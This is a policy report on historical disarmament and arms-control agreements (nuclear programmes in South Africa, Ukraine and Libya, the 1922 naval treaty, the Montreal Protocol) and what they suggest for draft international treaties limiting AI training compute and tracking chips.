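Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear materials, arrived in South Africa in November 1991 to establish whether it had declared all its enriched uranium. In principle, they could check this by accounting for uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The amount that enters a plant in natural uranium must equal the amount that leaves in the enriched product, in the depleted leftovers and in losses.

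The uranium left over from enrichment caused most of the difficulty in verifying the inventory. It filled more than 270 cylinders, which together held far more uranium-235 than the bombs did, and nobody had measured it accurately because it was nearly worthless. If the cylinders held 300 tonnes of uranium, an error of only 0.02 percentage points in their estimated average uranium-235 content would leave 60 kilograms of uranium-235 unaccounted for, enough for a gun-type bomb. The inspectors spent 21 months comparing the declared output with the plant's operating records before the IAEA accepted the inventory in September 1993.

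The weapons themselves were also hard to check, because South Africa had destroyed them along with most of the records. Kelley (2023), the only vetted weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff at the time, describes doing this work in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. It took about 30 person-days in the field. South Africa let the inspectors visit every site they asked for, but it barred questions about foreign suppliers and about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley found South Africa's account true as far as anyone could tell. Published totals still differ, with Stumpf and the CIA counting six completed bombs out of seven planned and Kelley counting seven devices.

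The IAEA monitored some of the old machine tools until 2004 and did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. No international body verified the end of the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

De Klerk said that South Africa would "never be able to build a nuclear device again", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. This was an exaggeration, because the country kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, which it has used under inspection to make medical isotopes, and people who had built a bomb once could have done so again. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues for such reasons that truly irreversible disarmament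 is a fiction. Inspectors can, however, provide early warning that a country has started again.

### Ukraine in 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and more than 40 heavy bombers in Ukraine. On paper, this was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. But Russia kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not order a launch, though it could probably have prevented one from its territory.

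Ukrainian engineers might eventually have bypassed the locks on the nuclear weapons, since a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles. Keeping a working arsenal would have been much harder. Warheads need regular maintenance, which Russian specialists provided, and Ukraine had no plant that could make new ones. Its economy was collapsing, and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm. Trying to seize control of the weapons would have risked sanctions and perhaps a Russian attack.

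In return for giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power plants, relief from some of its debts to Russia and American money to dismantle the missiles. Under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. None of them promised to defend it, but they agreed to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine was attacked with nuclear weapons. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

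Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Many people concluded that Ukraine should have kept its weapons. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum as American president, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to disarm. Ukraine would very likely have been safer in 2022 with working nuclear weapons, but it did not have a usable force in 1994 and could only have tried to build one over several years, against the wishes of every major power. The stronger lesson is that Ukraine permanently gave up its weapons in return for a promise that nobody had to enforce.

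### Libya in 2003

Libya had even less to give up. According to Kelley, it had thousands of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan. It had produced no bomb material and, as far as inspectors could tell, had not tried to build the device in the drawings. In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts, and in December Libya announced it would abandon the programme.

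Kelley attributes Libya's 2003 decision to give up its nuclear weapons program to the invasion of Iraq that year, which made Libya fear that it would be next. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, also wanted to end the sanctions that were hurting its oil trade. Libya let inspectors into about 20 sites and the United States took away the centrifuge equipment, though Libya had no promise of protection. Kelley reports that Libya quickly stopped cooperating once the United States and Britain had lifted sanctions, because it had got what it wanted.

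In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarmament had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. But Libya's programme was failing in 2003 and might well have produced nothing by 2011. Continuing it could also have brought on an attack years earlier. Even if North Korea's argument is wrong, a leader who believes it will demand much more in return for disarming, or refuse altogether.

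Iraq is stronger evidence for the same fear. By the end of 1992, inspectors and bombing had destroyed most of its nuclear facilities. Iraq cooperated extensively with the IAEA in 2003, and the inspectors found no sign of a renewed programme, but the United States invaded anyway. A government that has disarmed may still be unable to convince an enemy that it has.

### What research on nuclear reversal has found

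More than thirty states have sought nuclear weapons and only ten have acquired them, according to Gheorghe's *Market of Doom*. About two-thirds of the states that sought a bomb therefore failed or stopped before building one, although one or two may still be trying. Of the ten that succeeded, only South Africa gave up its weapons. These figures leave out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons.

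Most of the states that ended nuclear weapons programmes were still doing research or trying to acquire a way to make bomb material when they stopped. Sweden worked on bomb designs until the 1960s. The United States pressed South Korea in the 1970s, and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s, to end programmes that could have led them to lose American protection. Argentina and Brazil, which had no serious quarrel with each other by then, opened their facilities to mutual inspection in the early 1990s.

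In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite uses the term "nuclear reversal" for states that start towards a bomb and then slow down or stop. He distinguishes this from hedging, in which a state keeps the ability to build one quickly. He mainly credits the United States for the small number of nuclear states, arguing that it created a political climate that encouraged others to hold back. He also warns that some of the states that held back could change their minds.

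Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* puts more weight on bargaining. It argues that states accept deals, often initiated by the United States, to end their nuclear programmes because they know refusal could lead to military action. Libya fits this account well, but South Africa doesn't, since it disarmed without a deal and nobody was threatening to bomb it.

A statistical study by Mattiacci and Jones treats proliferation as a series of stages that a state can move through in either direction, and estimates what makes each move more likely. States with more of the necessary technology were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to reverse course. Their proposed explanation is that a state gives up less by stopping if it can start again. South Africa kept its uranium, and countries such as Sweden and Brazil kept their nuclear industries.

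Mattiacci and Jones also found that the treaties and institutions against proliferation discourage states from starting programmes, but make states that already have programmes less likely to stop. This could be partly because the NPT puts off governments with only a mild interest in the bomb, so those that start anyway are unusually determined.

All this work depends on records that governments have tried to hide or destroy. Levite (2019) warns that without good primary evidence, researchers will misread what states did. South Africa destroyed its blueprints. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost its day-to-day files on the South African inspections, then shredded some after they turned up in 2008.

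### Suppliers that agree not to sell

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, examines how states get nuclear technology rather than why they want the bomb. When many countries sell nuclear equipment, a buyer can play them off against one another to get a lower price or looser inspections. The great powers can prevent this by organising the sellers into a cartel whose members all refuse to sell the most dangerous technology, namely enrichment plants and the reprocessing plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The cartel can still sell reactors to buyers that accept inspections.

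Whether great powers can organise such a cartel depends, in this theory, on how many of them there are and how fierce their rivalry is. Gheorghe compiled records of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared trade in them with the spread of the bomb:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | One every 4 years |
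| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | The United States alone | 1 | One in 24 years |

India's nuclear test of 1974 was the turning point. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union, though still rivals, began working together on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Any member can block a sale by objecting. India, Israel and China had been able to exploit competition among sellers, but Brazil and Iraq came to the market later and faced a united group. Gheorghe expects the controls to weaken as the world again has several competing great powers.

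Three periods are a small sample, and other things changed at the same time. The NPT took effect in 1970, for example, and by then some of the countries that most wanted a bomb already had one. Of the three states that built a bomb after 1974, South Africa developed its own enrichment process, and smugglers helped Pakistan and North Korea. A cartel makes the bomb slower and more expensive to acquire, but a determined government can still get one. A cartel also works only against newcomers, since refusing to sell enrichment plants did not disarm the states that already had bombs.

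### Conditions for giving up a weapon

| | What it gave up | Its protection afterwards | Threat at the time | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | Working biological weapons | Its own nuclear weapons | Unchanged | Slight |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six untested bombs | None | Mostly gone | Sanctions and isolation |
| Ukraine, 1994–96 | Warheads it could not launch | Written promises | Russia, already feared | Strong |
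| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuge parts and drawings | None | American attack | Strong |

Each country gave up something that had little military value to it, though the reasons for the low value differed. The United States had a better weapon for the same purpose, South Africa no longer faced the enemy its bombs were meant for, and Ukraine and Libya could not use what they had. A substitute deterrent or a foreign protector can make up for the loss, as they did for the United States and South Korea respectively, but a country needs neither if the threat has disappeared.

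Outside pressure seems to work best early, before a government has a weapon and before the people who build it have become powerful. It was strong against Ukraine and Libya, neither of which had a usable bomb. Decades of isolation did not disarm South Africa while it still felt threatened. Stumpf thinks pressure helps only up to a point, and that further progress requires settling the regional conflict first.

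These conditions come from countries that gave something up, so they make disarmament look easier than it is. Suppose 30 governments start nuclear programmes. The bomb is worth 2 points to 20 of them and 10 points to the other 10, and sanctions would take 5 points from any government that continued. The 20 stop and the 10 carry on. A researcher would find that sanctions had worked in two-thirds of cases, but the same sanctions would not stop any of the remaining 10.

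A count of abandoned programmes may also understate what pressure has achieved, because it leaves out governments that never started one for fear of punishment. But this deterrent effect applies only to countries that don't yet have the weapon. None of the four cases shows a country giving up a usable weapon that it still relied on against an active threat.

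## Limits agreed among a few producers: warships in 1922 and CFCs in 1987

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan gave up battleships they could have used, each on condition that the others did the same. Nixon attached no such condition when he renounced biological weapons. In 1987 a larger group of countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few countries made nearly all the world's battleships and most of its CFCs, so the two agreements help show whether restraint is easier when there are few producers.

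### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War all three navies had large building programmes, and all three governments wanted to save money. When a conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they scrap capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and gave a number for each navy. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), compares the proposal with the result. The last column shows the treaty's long-term limits:

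| | Ships Hughes wanted scrapped or cancelled | Their tonnage | Tonnage actually given up | Limit on capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 unfinished, 15 older | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 4 unfinished, 19 older | 583,000 | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 8 planned, 7 unfinished, 10 older | 449,000 | 415,000 | 315,000 |

France and Italy accepted limits of 175,000 tons each, so the ratio between the five countries' limits was about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The five countries signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, less than three months after the conference opened.

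The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), barred members from starting new capital ships until November 1931, with a few exceptions. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Navies had six months to disarm most of the ships they were giving up, and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. Members also could not build warships above the limits for other countries, which stopped outsiders from buying the kinds of ships members had given up.

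#### Counting ships

The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. Battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide", as 19FortyFive puts it, and a shipyard needed years to build one. The treaty named the 70 ships that members could keep for the time being. Members had to tell one another when they laid the keel of a replacement and how large it would be.

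The treaty provided for no inspectors. Countries hardly needed them to count each other's ships, but weight was harder to check. In the mid-1930s Italy began building battleships of more than 40,000 tons and claimed that they were within the limit, and nobody could disprove this just by looking at the ships.

#### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes navy leaders advising their chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, to accept the lower ratio because Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers if the conference failed. Hughes's leverage came more from the ships the United States could build than from those it already had. He also knew how far Japan would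 go, because American codebreakers were reading the delegation's messages.

Costlow argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. Britain was cutting its navy, the US Congress wanted to spend less, and Katō admitted that Japan could not afford his building plan. These pressures explain why the three governments were willing to negotiate, but not why they needed a treaty. Japan's navy leaders predicted a much fiercer building race if the talks collapsed, so they evidently did not expect a shortage of money to prevent one.

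#### The race in cruisers

Hughes had wanted to apply the same ratios to smaller warships, but Britain and France refused. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many a country could build. The maximum size soon became the usual one, and the navies competed to build the best cruiser the rules allowed. Costlow reports that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design and meant these ships to substitute for battleships. The navies also continued to compete in submarines.

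The treaty did prevent a race in the most powerful ships, though it moved some of the effort to weaker ones. Krepon goes too far in concluding that the ten-year break in battleship building was a fiction, because no cruiser could fight a battleship on equal terms. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its diameter, so a battleship's 16-inch shell weighed about eight times as much as a cruiser's 8-inch shell.

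In 1930 the main naval powers agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. They also extended the break in battleship building through 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

#### Japan's withdrawal

Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and had failed to persuade the other members to end the treaty jointly. Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced* reported Saito's offer to scrap half the Japanese navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum as Japan. Equal fleets would have favoured Japan, which had only one ocean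 to defend.

In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted Japan's decision but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for everybody, and members had agreed on no penalty for leaving. Japan risked only a shipbuilding race, and that threat had weakened considerably by then because the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. Its 1936 plans would not have brought the fleet up to the old limits until 1942.

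R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites this history to argue against a binding agreement on AI. It says that years of planning within the limits left the other navies at a disadvantage when Japan quit. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later blamed the lack of ships on Congress, the president and public opinion. His argument is convincing for ships the treaties allowed, but Costlow adds that Congress held back money partly because it expected further treaties to make new ships useless. So even if every country complies, a treaty can weaken the threat that made rivals sign it.

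### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn and are not very poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. They also last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

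1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer.

Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs might deplete the ozone layer, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. World production fell and then recovered as other uses grew. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives the combined output of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, as 812,522 tonnes in 1974 and 806,476 tonnes in 1987. About 77% of the 1987 total came from the United States and the European Community. These figures cover only companies that reported to an industry association, so they leave out the Soviet Union and China. McDonald lists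 just seven American producers of CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

#### The schedule of cuts

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it limited, so no government had to accept the limits while most of the market remained free of them. The protocol took effect in January 1989.

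Less than 2% of the chemicals escaped during manufacture, and most of the rest escaped from millions of scattered products that nobody could monitor. The negotiators therefore limited production and consumption. They defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, and weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. CFC-113, for example, had a weight of 0.8, so a country could meet a required cut of 100 weighted tonnes by giving up 100 tonnes of CFC-11 or 125 tonnes of CFC-113.

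The original schedule froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50% in 1998. European countries could have met the 50% cut by giving up spray cans alone, which accounted for 51% of their consumption of the two main CFCs. In 1992 members agreed to end production in developed countries by 1 January 1996, as *Chemical and Engineering News* reported in *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*. Developing countries had until 2010, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*.

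#### The trade ban

Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries that did not join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, they had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that joined could not export CFCs to non-members. Members were to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose some foreign suppliers and many of its foreign customers.

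The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country gains 5 points by staying out and making CFCs freely, but loses 10*m* points, where *m* is the share of the world market inside the agreement. The country is 2 points better off outside if *m* is 0.3, but 1.7 points worse off if *m* is two-thirds, the share needed for the protocol to take effect. These numbers are invented to illustrate how early members could make joining attractive to the rest.

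Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could avoid its import bans by following its rules and reporting their data. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did about CFCs, whereas American chip controls apply to China whether or not it slows AI development.

#### The fund for poorer countries

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. China and India then had about two billion people, so their combined allowance was roughly 600,000 tonnes a year. That was three-quarters of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the reporting companies produced in 1987. Neither country had joined by late 1989. McDonald thought they were waiting to see how much help they would get.

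In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and richer countries promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Balsillie Papers' *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes the fund's decades of support for new chemicals and training. The timing suggests that the trade ban alone would not have brought in the two largest developing countries, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the money.

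#### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont had opposed strict regulation for years, but by December 1986 it supported worldwide limits on production, according to *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986). Smith (1998) reports that it then lobbied for a binding agreement and later for a stronger one. But in early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times). *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Heckert credited a new study by scientists NASA had brought together.

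DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a legal limit on CFCs, which would create a market for more expensive substitutes that it was well placed to sell. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* argues that producers changed their minds only after they had found substitutes, which is true only if a promising chemical counts as one. In 1988 DuPont's main candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners, HFC-134a, still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals it would sell next, and the protocol gave it a reason to finish developing them.

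The company could also afford the change because CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, around 2% of its revenue. By contrast, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would give up the product its business depends on if it stopped developing frontier models.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 all members should have stopped making CFCs for uses that release them into the air. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25%, after 2012.

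They found the increase by measuring how fast the gas was disappearing. Laboratories regularly analyse air from remote places such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where local pollution seldom affects the results. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, with an average lifetime of about 52 years, so the change in the total amount is:

change per year = emissions − (amount in the air / 52)

With about 5.3 million tonnes in the air, roughly 102,000 tonnes break down each year. If old foam and equipment leak 54,000 tonnes, the total should fall by 48,000. If it falls by only 35,000, somebody is releasing another 13,000. The figures are rounded, and changes in the winds can also affect the measurements. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north.

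Old products were unlikely to explain the rise in emissions. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* estimated leaks from existing foam and equipment and could not reproduce the rise without adding new production.

In 2019 Rigby and colleagues, also in *Nature*, traced much of the gas to eastern China using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there jumped whenever the wind brought polluted air from a source. The researchers used weather models to work out where the air in each sample had come from, then calculated which pattern of emissions best fitted the jumps. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the region's share of the global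 increase at around 60%. The rest remains unexplained, partly because many industrial regions have no monitoring station nearby.

After the 2018 findings, Chinese officials inspected foam factories, which were the most likely users. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their average before the rise.

The cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it, and it ended within about two years of the report. Air sampling revealed a small violation without access to any factory, though production was probably larger than emissions because new foam holds most of its gas for years. Other violations may be harder to stop. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples to show that the region was still releasing 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFCs. Countries are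 still allowed to make that chemical as an ingredient for other products, so finding it in the air does not prove illegal production.

### What having few producers achieved

| | Warships | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Three large naval powers, with France and Italy behind | The United States and Western Europe, then Japan, the Soviet Union and others |
| How cheating showed | Ships in yards and harbours | Gas in the air, after a delay |
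| Substitutes | Cruisers and submarines | Less harmful chemicals |
| Military value | Very high | Slight |
| Penalty for staying out or leaving | None, except the risk of a race | Loss of trade |
| Result | Ended in 1936 | Still in force |

In 1922 Hughes could reach a deal in three months because three countries mattered most and no outsider could replace the ships they scrapped. But one dissatisfied member out of five was enough to end the naval treaty. A small group of countries could also put most of the world CFC market under one set of rules, but CFC production was easier to start elsewhere than warship building. A company in Taiwan was planning to begin in 1989, and 20 years later illegal producers in China could still make CFC-11. Without the trade ban and the fund, factories might have moved to countries outside the protocol.

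Substitutes kept the naval arms race going but made the CFC limits easier to accept. Navies could use cruisers for some of a battleship's military work, while HFC-134a could replace a CFC without harming ozone. For AI, better algorithms would act more like the cruisers, since a developer limited to a fixed amount of compute could still use them to build a more dangerous model.

### Whether AI is too different

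Critics of the comparison say that both agreements dealt with unusually easy problems. Consumers could replace CFCs without giving up refrigerators, but no product offers a country the benefits of frontier AI without its dangers. Battleships took so long to build that a country leaving the treaty gave its rivals years of warning. Japan gave notice in 1934, and its first battleship above the treaty's limit entered service in December 1941. By contrast, Moonshot needed only three months to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. R Street adds that outsiders cannot tell whether AI research complies with a treaty, and that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

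The point about time is hard to answer for a country that already has the chips. A country without them would need years to make or acquire enough, which is closer to the situation in 1922. Chips also partly answer the point about tonnage, since inspectors can count them even if they cannot measure a model's abilities from its size. Several draft treaties rely on such counts. But tonnage was a fairly stable measure of a ship's power. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a compute limit would have to fall to a sixth of its level every year just to keep models from improving. The falling CFC limits are a better precedent than the fixed naval ones, though no CFC limit had to fall nearly so fast.

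*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because AI has so many uses, and warns that arms control becomes harder when more countries can get a technology. It adds that agreements are more likely to work if they draw clear lines. The naval treaty did this by limiting only particular kinds of ship. A comparable agreement might limit only the largest training runs, but that risks moving competition to smaller ones.

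Some writers still see the old agreements as useful models. War on the Rocks presents the naval treaty as a hopeful example for reducing risks among three rival powers today, because it regulated naval competition through the 1920s and into the 1930s. A pause in AI development of similar length would be very valuable to anyone who thinks safety research mainly needs time. The Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action* argues that governments can adapt the Montreal Protocol's trade rewards and penalties to other problems.

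Trade penalties might well persuade a middle-sized country to join an AI agreement, particularly if members could cut off its chip supply and would restore it once the country complied. Whether penalties would persuade China or the United States is much less clear. The Montreal Protocol never had to overcome a great power's belief that CFCs were essential to its security. Either country could also answer a trade ban with one of its own.

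## Draft treaties that would use the chip supply to stop AI development

Several groups of researchers have drafted AI treaties that would count chips much as the naval treaty counted battleships. The most detailed is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has 15 articles with notes on each. It would halt the development of stronger general-purpose models, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

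### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft limits the number of operations in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² operations | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
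| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Switzerland's Apertus, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴. The limit on further training deals with models whose weights are already public. Nobody can stop people from running those models, but improving one with 10²³ operations of extra training would take about six months on 16 chips.

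For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster and move it to a declared facility, though owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could hide chips by reporting them as scrap. The deadline looks unrealistic, since the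 draft's appendix gives authorities until the second year to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

Inspectors would track new chips from the processor and memory factories, through packaging and testing, to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. This is because a country that had stockpiled machines could leave the treaty and keep making chips for years.

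The most contentious article restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. To check this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, few enough for governments to watch.

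#### Enforcement

The governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet veto weakened the Biological Weapons Convention in a similar way. If an inspection were vetoed, countries would still have their own satellites and spies, and inspectors would still be stationed permanently at declared sites.

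A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to disable or hand over its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Japan faced no such requirement when it left the naval treaty. It is hard to see how anyone could make the United States or China comply with this clause. Scher and colleagues mention a possible remedy: each country could let the other install switches that can permanently shut down its clusters.

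### How many chips a banned training run needs

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days (10²⁴ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹⁹), which a cheat could spread over many chips or many days:

| Chips in the cluster | Time for 10²² operations | For 10²⁴ | For 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
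| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that a chip working with less precise 8-bit numbers could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would make every run 2.5 times as fast. Sixteen chips would then need two years for 10²⁴ operations. At either speed, the treaty can safely ignore someone with a few chips at home, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is a problem because it could exceed the main limit within a month.

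### Finding the chips and checking their use

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate methods of verification by how much technical work they still need:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking shipments from manufacturers, inspecting data centres, watching for new chip factories, espionage, protecting whistleblowers |
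| Medium: needs significant work | Inspecting chip factories, gathering chips in declared data centres, monitoring AI research |
| Low: no working prototype | Chips that report their location, devices that limit what a chip can do |

These ratings leave out politics. Nothing technical prevents Chinese inspectors from visiting an American military data centre, but the Pentagon might.

#### Counting chips

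New chips are the easiest to count, because so few companies make the processors, the memory and the machines. Chips that customers already have are much harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Tracking chips also requires knowing where they are, and Epoch AI has traced just 15% of them to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

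#### Satellites and electricity records

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

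Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts is fairly unusual, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find clusters of 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them, and that a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000.

Satellite monitoring works much better for a limit of 10²⁶ operations than for one of 10²⁴, because a cluster too small to see from space would take years to reach the higher limit but only weeks to pass the lower one. Even a visible cluster of 10,000 chips would need only three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have to know about it before the run began.

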